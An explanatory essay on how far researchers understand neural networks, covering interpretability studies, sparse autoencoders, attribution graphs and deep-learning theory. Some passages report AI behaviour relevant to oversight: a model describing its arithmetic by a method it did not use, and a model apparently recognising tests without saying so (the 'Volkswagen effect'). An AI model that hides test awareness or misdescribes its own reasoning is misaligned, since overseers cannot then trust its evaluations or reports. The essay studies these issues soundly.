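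But the recipe includes the training data, which nobody can describe briefly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset", a huge collection of labelled photographs, as part of their account of vision. It also suggests that shorter descriptions of trained networks probably exist, since only certain sets of weights perform well and these may have something in common.

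The bigger weakness is that even a complete recipe for training a network may not explain how the network works. An engineer could follow the recipe exactly, down to the random starting weights, and produce the same chess network without knowing how many moves ahead it looks.

### Weather, rocket exhaust and new kinds of wheat

One reader of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, a post on an online forum, objected that understanding at the algorithmic level may be too much to ask. A large network is a dense web of causes, and understanding it in this sense means replacing the web with a few named causes, so that a person can reason about what will happen without using the original network. He wrote that people don't understand the weather, the flow inside rocket exhaust, their own immune systems or anybody else's brain by this standard, yet they are still comfortable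 flying on a plane.

He added that people can control a process even if they can't intervene at every point. Nobody can steer rocket exhaust after ignition, but engineers can redesign the rocket. Similarly, people have a good idea of what will happen if they change a model's training data. He predicted that every language model that is good at chess was trained on a lot of chess.

Another reader sorted inventions by whether anyone can easily answer the question "why is it doing that?" Somebody usually can for planes, bridges and ordinary software, but often nobody can for trained networks, cultivated plant varieties and many medicines. He still thought it at least a little misleading to tell the public that "we have no idea" how any of them work.

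That is a good objection to the post's title, but not to what Hinton told Pelley, because he denied only an exact understanding. An immunologist could accept the same statement about the immune system. The post's defenders replied that people feel safe with AI partly because they take it for ordinary software that somebody wrote and understands. If so, it is news to them that AI belongs in the same group as medicines, even if medicines are mostly fine. One reader also pointed out that a drug endangers only people who take it.

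AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that scientists study complex systems through their higher-level properties, just as meteorologists study the atmosphere without tracing every molecule. As a compromise, perhaps researchers should stop studying a network's individual parts and look for higher-level properties equivalent to temperature and pressure.

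Lillicrap and Kording give a reason for doubt, although they were writing mainly about brains. Gas atoms are all alike and soon lose any trace of what happened to them earlier, so averages describe them well. Each brain cell may be different, and its connections may reflect the animal's whole life. A network's weights also differ from one another and carry the effects of its whole training, so averaging them could discard the details that make the network useful. Their argument suggests that a rough description would leave out much of what the system has learned, though it might still be helpful. They accept that one might predict simple things like eye movements.

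### What each side would have to show

Part of this dispute is about what "understand" means. Guest and her colleagues say people understand a chess network if they know its structure and what it is for. For now, Lillicrap and Kording would accept knowing how to train it and what different training would do. Zakai and Hinton want to know the steps by which it picks a move.

Lillicrap and Kording set a harder test, saying that a really useful description of trained networks would let people write a network directly, without training it. Marr set a similar standard when he complained that discovering a brain cell that responds to hands "did not allow us to program one".

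For today's largest models, people know the structure and the purpose, a fair amount about the training, and some of the steps, but they can't write the program. Nearly everyone in the argument could agree with that. No experiment will show which part counts as "understanding", but a scientist who tells a parliament that nobody understands AI ought to say which part she means.

Whether the middle of a network contains anything worth knowing is a factual question. Guest and colleagues could win this part of the argument by showing that large networks store correlations and do nothing more interesting with them. They could also win it by showing that experts can predict a new network's behavior from its code, objective and training data, before anyone runs it or looks inside. The experts would have to say how it will handle kinds of problem that were not in the data. If they could do this reliably,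 Hinton's complaint would lose most of its force. Knowing that a model trained on chess will play chess isn't enough, because the argument is about how it plays.

To support Hinton's claim, researchers have to find steps inside a network that its builders didn't know about, and show that knowing them helps, for example by predicting a failure that everybody had missed. Observing that networks are large and confusing isn't enough, because that is also true of systems people understand. Researchers have made a start by finding that chess networks compute things like the value of the pieces, but a chess player would have looked for piece values anyway. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that researchers who test their methods on simple, familiar cases may build methods that find only the mechanisms they already expect. A mechanism that nobody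 had thought of, and that held up in further experiments, would be much better evidence.

Such discoveries would count against Guest and her colleagues, because they would show that there was something to discover. They would also make it less true that nobody understands these systems.

Hinton's suggestion that simple explanations may not exist needs a different kind of support. Gyges expects that as networks get more efficient, the only correct explanation of what one does will be the whole network, so that "the map and the territory are the same size". This is a guess that nobody has proved for any large model. Lillicrap and Kording thought researchers might want to look for such a proof, but allowed that people may yet learn to understand these networks. If someone found one, it would be reasonable to say, on mathematical grounds, that people cannot understand a network, at least in the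 sense of having a short account of it.

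## How much of a trained model can researchers now explain?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained a small neural network almost completely in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and found that it added numbers in a way nobody had planned. They trained it on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 80 gives 140 − 113 = 27.

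The network was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, but with one layer instead of dozens. That layer had four attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 512 hidden units. Each number had its own token, so the input didn't encode that 61 comes after 60. Nanda's team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest, and it eventually got nearly all of them right.

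### Adding by going round a circle

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead puts the numbers on a circle. Each step from one number to the next is a turn of *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, so the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because 113 steps make a whole number of full turns and lead back to the same point.

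The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

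The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 60 + 80 with *k* = 14, the number 60 goes 60 × 14/113 turns round the circle, which is seven full turns and 49/113 of another, so it ends up at about 156°. The number 80 ends up 103/113 of the way round, at about 328°. The cosines of these angles are −0.914 and 0.849, and the sines are 0.405 and −0.528. The identities then give the total a cosine of about −0.56 and a sine of about 0.83, which is the point 39/113 of the way round. The number 27 is at exactly that point, since 27 × 14/113 is three full turns and 39/113 of another, so it scores 1.

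One circle isn't enough to single out the right answer, 27, because 35 sits 38/113 of the way round, close enough to 27 to score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 27 would score 5 and 35 would score only about 1.4.

### How Nanda's team checked

This network has more than 200,000 weights, and it is easy to see patterns in that many numbers, so Nanda and his colleagues tested their explanation by interfering with the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from a short formula in sines and cosines, using one value of *k* for each unit. Accuracy didn't change, and the error, already tiny, rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced the error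 by 70%. The formula fitted the other 79 units less well, so even this explanation is not quite complete.

The explanation also let Nanda's team detect learning that the test results didn't show. The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it improved suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. Because the team knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier copies. They found the circular method forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test results stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay (the same gradual shrinking of weights that Hinton used in 1986) removed the answers the network had memorised.

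This is strong evidence against the view of Guest and her colleagues that people who know a network's structure, purpose and data already understand it. Nanda's team knew all of that and still had to discover the network's method. But they did discover it, which counts just as much against the view that trained networks must stay mysterious.

The work took a lot of manual effort, and the explanation doesn't necessarily apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same sums, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that the circuits share. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a different kind of network, which answers sums by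 generating images.

Multiplication on the same sort of clock long looked much messier. Networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had learned a less understandable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been analyzing the networks with the wrong mathematics. On a clock with seven positions, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. Multiplying 2 by 6 is therefore the same as multiplying 3² by 3³, and adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5. (The ordinary answer is 12, and 12 − 7 is 5.) When the numbers are put in this order, multiplication becomes addition, and the analysis shows the network using only a few frequencies.

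That is relevant to Hinton's suggestion that some networks have no simple explanation. For years the multiplication networks seemed to have none, because people had been examining them in the wrong way. The same may or may not be true of other networks.

### Why single units are hard to read

Most hidden units in the addition network use only one frequency, but a typical unit in a language model responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this fits earlier theoretical work, including a 1981 paper by Hinton.

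The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units as long as only a few are active at a time. For example, two units can hold three features if "dog" is the pattern (1, 0), "bridge" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "France" is (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows pointing in evenly spaced directions. Researchers can test for a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding up the results. If only "bridge" is active, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so ignoring negative scores gives the right answer. If "dog" and "bridge" are both active, each scores only about 0.5, because they partly cancel out. The first unit goes up for dogs and down for both bridges and France, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

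A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the patterns. Researchers run a model on a lot of text and record the activations at one layer. They then train a second, much smaller network to copy them. Each list of activations goes in, passes through a very wide hidden layer and should come out unchanged. The catch is that only a few of the hidden units may be active at once. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild each list *x* from a small selection of standard patterns:

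*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a pattern that stays the same for every text, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Nearly all the *f*s are zero. Researchers treat each pattern as a possible feature, read the texts that activate it most strongly and try to name it.

Sharkey and his co-authors report that when Leo Gao and colleagues fed GPT-4 copies of its own internal activity, made by an autoencoder with 16 million patterns, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The patterns had therefore missed a good deal of what GPT-4 used, and later work found that such errors aren't simply random noise.

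Adding more patterns would reduce the errors, but at the extreme there would be one for every example, which would explain nothing. The patterns also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lack a good pattern for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the patterns were the model's natural building blocks. It isn't clear that superposition is the right theory, or that networks have such building blocks.

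To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know how its features connect, which even a complete list of features would not show. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, feature analysis describes activations "in isolation", but many of a model's abilities come from components working together across layers.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other as the model produces an answer.

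To make such a diagram, the researchers first trained a substitute for the model in which 30 million features replace the ordinary hidden units. For each prompt, they copied the real model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up for what the features missed. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The full diagram is too complicated to read, so they removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

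The result is a hypothesis about the real model, because the substitute model might reach the same answer in a different way. To test it, the researchers turned groups of features up or down in the real model and observed how its answers changed.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is Austin. The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

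This is good evidence that the model used Texas as a step. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time. Even for a question this easy, it would be incomplete to say that the model only reasons or only remembers.

When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, the researchers found that it had features active for possible final words, including "rabbit", before it started the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Suppressing "rabbit" made it write a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated a word they had chosen in advance, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found signs of planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features didn't capture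 it.

### What the model says about its own arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One group of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another handles only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit step is modular addition again, on a clock with ten positions.

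When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and people usually describe it this way in writing, but the graph showed a different method. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by whatever method reduces its errors, so there is no reason to expect its explanation to match its method.

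This small example shows why people can't simply ask a model how it works. Hinton makes a similar point about people, who often make up explanations for their decisions afterwards, but researchers can at least check the model's explanation.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references, which nobody would have found out by asking the model. In one reference, the model had to give the year for volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal started, gives 1995, and the feature helped produce the final 5. When the researchers swapped it for one that adds two 9s, the model gave 1998.

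### About a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. That result is less impressive than it sounds because they chose the prompts, most of which were short, and decided what counted as satisfying. They also say that even in the successful cases, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

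The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they found that much the same features handled the meaning in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer. But they acknowledged that an important connection, between the idea of an opposite and the idea of "large", seemed to run through attention, which their method couldn't trace. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing some of these attention patterns.

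More generally, researchers can find different circuits for the same ability depending on the analysis they use, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024). Rudin's Rashomon sets present the same difficulty. Experiments like the California swap help by ruling out some of the alternatives.

### Google DeepMind's disappointing test

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, they should be useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by using them to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They worked with Gemma 2, one of Google's downloadable models, and made the task difficult by adding jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words were in a dangerous question.

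Researchers compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are about the simplest detectors anyone could build. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and gives a yes or no. The probe was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak that had not appeared in its training.

A detector using one feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on chats closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's copies of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the copies had lost some relevant information.

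The autoencoders were useful only for showing that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, so a detector could have told them apart without detecting harm. The team thought it could probably have found this without them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after testing them on many detection tasks, where combinations of simpler methods did just as well. Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so they aren't entirely independent.

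The features may still be real. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe was detecting a mixture of many others. But researchers can use the probe to catch harmful requests without knowing exactly what it detects. This supports Hinton's old argument for judging tools by their results, and weakens the case for the methods that were supposed to explain what happens inside the model.

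Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more basic problem. They made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they knew the right answers. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers have often judged autoencoders by how well they reproduce their input. These results suggest that an autoencoder can do this fairly well even when most of the features it finds are wrong.

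Google DeepMind's team first made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December 2025, it had also moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on practical safety problems, as Nanda and his colleagues said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some of the people best placed to carry out the more ambitious project had decided that their time was better spent elsewhere, though they hadn't proved that the project was impossible.

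### Is finding the circuit too hard in principle?

One natural way to explain a network is to find the smallest group of units that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network, either for one input or for all inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that this is computationally too hard in general.

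Researchers can't try every group, because a layer of 512 units, like the one in the addition network, has 2⁵¹² possible groups, a number with 155 digits. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Adolfi and colleagues showed this by turning one of those problems into a neural network. Suppose you want to know whether a crowd contains four people who all know each other. The network has one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other and two more. Its weights are set so that a group of 12 or fewer units can do the whole network's job only if four such people exist. The 12 units are four for the people, six for the pairs among them and the two extra ones. So anyone who could quickly find the smallest circuit in any network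 could also quickly find the four people, and the same method works for groups of any size.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, because no fast method is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. These results assume that P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists believe.

But a problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases people care about. The networks in the proof are artificial, and trained networks may have patterns that make the search much easier, as the addition network did. Researchers also don't usually need the smallest circuit, and a somewhat larger one would do if they could understand it. The theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks built from plain layers of units and also form part of every transformer. Adolfi and his colleagues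 call their work preliminary and say that researchers should look for methods that use what they know about particular networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

The theorems also don't prove Hinton's suggestion that a short explanation might not exist. Adolfi and colleagues showed that one can be very hard to find even when it does exist. The difference may matter little to a researcher with limited time, but the search would be pointless only if there were no short explanation to find.

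### Turning activations into English

One new method describes a model's activations in sentences instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) started with two copies of one of Anthropic's models. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a short description of them. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals, so the description has to contain useful information.

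A score of 0 means that the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. The method scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The measure does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They are in ordinary English largely because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model had sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data for a cause. They found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. This was a practical use of interpretability because it showed the developers what to fix.

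They also repeated the rabbit experiment. They edited a description of the model's activations so that "rabbit" became "mouse", turned both versions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were very odd.

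The descriptions can be wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the method might mention a specific king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and don't trust individual details. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. The result from Korznikov's group is another reason for caution, since their autoencoders also reproduced about 70% of the variation while missing most of the real features. The new method may do better because it works differently, but a score of 0.7 isn't enough to show that it does.

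Perhaps the most important use is finding out when a model has recognised a test. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions suggested that the model took 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified to be tests, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The model often didn't mention this in its answers. Nobody can check these figures directly, but the descriptions mentioned tests less often, as one would expect, when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic. If this holds up, developers can look for what Hinton called the Volkswagen effect without relying on what the model says.

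This method shows some of the information in a model's activations at one layer, but not how the model calculated that information, which an attribution graph tries to show. In that respect it is further from the standard set by the addition network, though it is much more useful.

Anthropic followed it in July 2026 with a paper claiming that Claude has a "small, privileged set of representations" that it can report on and reason with. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, these sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, the part of a model that is easiest to put into words may be a small part of what it does.

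Other researchers are trying to reduce the work this analysis takes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features, a job that takes people a lot of time. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to find one circuit for a whole task, instead of a new graph for every prompt, without testing each possible connection separately. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, says that most detailed circuit analyses have involved small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and that the quicker methods tend to give less reliable evidence about causes.

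### Is Anthropic going to meet its target?

Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As of December 2026, Anthropic has shown that interpretability can detect some. The Russian answers are a real example from a leading model, and no one could have offered such an example when he set the goal.

It is much harder to show that a method catches "most" problems, or catches them "reliably", because someone has to know how many it misses. The closest thing to a fair test is to plant a problem and see whether investigators find it. Fraser-Taliente's team did this with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave for an earlier study. AI agents with access to the descriptions were better at finding the cause than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. The result is encouraging,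 but it comes from one model with one planted problem, and problems that nobody planted may be harder to recognise.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would quite probably miss the calculations that mattered most for safety, and that finding nothing wrong should reassure people only slightly. The newer method is easier to use, but it produces false details, so it can mislead investigators as well as fail to inform them. On this evidence, Anthropic is unlikely to meet the target by the start of 2027. By the end of that year it might have a better case for having met it, if it publishes how often its methods find problems that the investigators didn't know about.

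### Ninety-nine per cent or a hundredth of one per cent?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than people thought. At OpenAI he had helped to develop methods for studying single units, and he had long been pessimistic. He changed his mind after going back to Inception v1, an old image network with a unit that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken this as a sign that such networks were hopelessly complex. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the unit was detecting a V shape common to cars and cats.

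Like the multiplication networks, this example made sense once somebody looked at it in the right way. But explaining one unit in an image network is far from explaining a language model. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

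News coverage of the essay gave very different figures. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) puts the share of explainable units at 90%, while 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, puts it at 99%. These figures don't necessarily contradict Hilton's, because knowing what each unit responds to is only part of knowing how a model works. The work particularly interested Sam Altman during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible purchase or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

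Researchers have measured different things in different models, so no single percentage would mean much. They can explain how the addition network does every sum, and a formula can replace most of its hidden units without changing its accuracy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they could explain part of what happened on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they confirmed some important steps by experiment. For Claude Opus 4.6, they can get a rough and sometimes mistaken description of the information at one layer.

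Nobody has measured what share of a leading model's behaviour researchers can explain, even to the standard of the Dallas example. The share is probably small, since each graph covers one prompt and people use these models for a very wide range of tasks. Hinton told Pelley in 2023 that people don't understand exactly how large networks do what they do. That is still true three years later, although researchers can now show some of the steps a model takes to reach a few particular answers.

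## Is there a scientific theory of why deep learning works?

Nanda and his colleagues worked out how their small network adds, but that doesn't explain why changing random weights a little at a time produces a method that also works on new sums. The same question arises for every neural network. Explaining what a particular network does and explaining why training works in general are separate problems, and someone could completely solve either one without solving the other.

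In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google started a public argument among researchers about why training works when he told a conference that "Machine learning has become alchemy." Some other researchers were wondering the same thing, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). Yann LeCun published an angry reply the next day.

### Alchemy and steam engines

NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, gave its Test of Time award to Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper on random features, a method in which training adjusts only the output weights and leaves the hidden units random. Rahimi complained in his acceptance speech that researchers' understanding of their methods was falling further behind the methods' practical success.

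One of his examples was a network with only two layers. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights step by step, didn't bring it even to a local minimum, where any small change makes the error worse. The problem had a condition number of 10^20, which is roughly how many times more sensitive the problem is to change in its most sensitive direction than in its least sensitive one.

The difficulty appears even with two weights, *a* and *b*. Suppose the error is ½(100,000*a*² + *b*²), which is smallest when both weights are zero. With a learning rate *η*, each step multiplies *a* by (1 − 100,000*η*) and *b* by (1 − *η*). If *η* is above 0.00002, *a* overshoots zero by more each time and the error grows without limit. If *η* is 0.00001, *a* reaches zero in one step, but *b* takes about 69,000 steps to halve, so the error drops sharply and then appears to stop falling.

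Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that a colleague had told them 10^20 seemed high, so they tried again with 10^5 and got similar behaviour. But they conceded that another of their examples, a failure they had blamed on the training method, was an ordinary software bug. A change in how a program rounded its numbers had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

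Gradient descent can fail on a two-layer network, so it seems odd that it works so well on networks with a hundred layers. Rahimi and Recht's explanation was that people keep changing a network's design until gradient descent can train it. On this view, backpropagation works well because researchers have kept the networks that suit it, not because it is an especially good way to learn. Three months earlier, Hinton had criticized backpropagation for a different reason, mostly that brains probably don't use it.

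In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone had the theory. Telescopes came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Complaining that theory lags behind practice, he wrote, is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz."

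LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he argued, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, even though the networks worked. They preferred methods with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. The methods he listed as inferior included "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the paper that had just won the award.

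Rahimi's reply, *Response to Yann LeCun*, was friendlier. He agreed that alchemical methods are useful and said he had no interest in maths for its own sake. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from, because at present "What we do looks like magic". So the two men agreed that the methods worked and that the theory was missing. Rahimi hadn't asked anyone to give up a method because it lacked a theory, though LeCun's account of the history of neural networks is a good reason not to.

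The steam engine is a more doubtful comparison. In a VentureBeat article, Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected that such engineering rested on natural science, whereas deep learning began with a metaphor about the brain. The battery may be a better example for LeCun. Tomaso Poggio of MIT points out that within about 20 years of Volta inventing the battery in 1800, people had electric motors and were doing electrochemistry, although nobody understood electricity until much later.

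Poggio said this while chairing a panel that included Hinton on 7 October 2023, the day before CBS broadcast Hinton's interview with Scott Pelley. Asked whether researchers should put more work into theory, Hinton said he would ignore the question: "I don't do theory and my math isn't good enough" (transcript in CBMM, 2023). When Poggio pressed him, he said he had nothing against theory and just preferred practical things. This affects how much weight to give his claim that "we" don't understand neural networks, because he knows firsthand how hard it is to understand individual units but has less authority on what mathematicians might be able to prove.

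Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, doubted that anyone would find a theory as precise as those in physics, because neural networks are too complex, but he was "completely certain" that less precise theory would remain useful. Pietro Perona of Caltech said theorists were trying to explain a field that kept changing, with perhaps 50,000 very smart people trying things out. He thought their best result so far was about how to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones.

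### A network that can memorise anything

Overfitting is also where the older theory ran into trouble. Suppose a learner chooses the best of *M* possible rules after seeing *n* examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source will exceed its error rate on the old ones by at most

√((ln *M* + ln 20) / 2*n*).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this comes to about 2.2 percentage points, so a rule that did well in training will almost certainly do well afterwards.

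Now suppose the learner can fit any set of answers. There are 2^*n* ways to answer *n* yes-or-no questions, so the learner must have at least 2^*n* rules to choose from. The formula then gives at least 0.59, however many examples there are. Tossing a coin gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong on average, so a guarantee that the learner gets no more than 59% wrong is worthless.

Large neural networks are learners of this kind. In 2016 Recht and several colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned every label. *Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about deep learning theory, calls this a classic result. Nothing in the pictures predicted the labels, so the networks could only have memorised them. Yet the same kind of network, trained the same way on the real labels, does well on new pictures. Even Hinton's family-tree network had far more weights than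 training facts, and it still got most of the held-out answers right.

The size of a network therefore can't explain why it generalises. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples perfectly. Most of them would presumably fail on new examples, yet gradient descent somehow tends to find the good ones. A popular explanation is that training favours simple functions and that simple functions predict real data well. That may well be right, but researchers have defined "simple" precisely only in very specific cases.

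### The case for a mechanics of learning

Fourteen researchers think this situation is about to improve. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict a theory they call learning mechanics. They begin by conceding that understanding "remains primitive", that people still find most methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, they write that work on large models "remains more alchemy than science." Imbue (2026), the company where Simon works, announced the paper and said of deep learning's success, "We still largely don't know why."

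They are optimistic because researchers know the learning rule and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, because billions of weights affect each other and the data are hard to describe. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic post by someone who works in the area, describes deep learning as the opposite of physics in this respect. Physicists had Newton's laws long before they found the deeper laws of relativity, while deep learning researchers have had the lowest-level rule from the start.

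The comparison with mechanics is fairly literal, because a network's weights move during training much as an object moves through space, with the slopes of the error acting as forces. Simon and colleagues want to predict averages over the whole system, like the pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording had doubted that averages would work for systems whose parts are all different, so it matters whether they have worked so far.

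Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, units multiply and add but don't then apply the usual fixed function. The smallest one passes its input through two weights, *u* and *v*, multiplying it by *uv*. Suppose the correct multiplier is *s*. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so learning is very slow while both are tiny and speeds up as they grow. If *u* and *v* start equal, *uv* grows at the rate 2*uv*(*s* − *uv*).

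If a network learns two separate patterns in this way, with strengths of 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.001, it will have learned only 1.4% of the weaker pattern by the time it has half learned the stronger one. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks learn patterns one after another, the strongest first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones. Some theorists think this helps networks generalise, because they learn the signal before the noise, and it is at least a definite proposal about what "simple" might mean.

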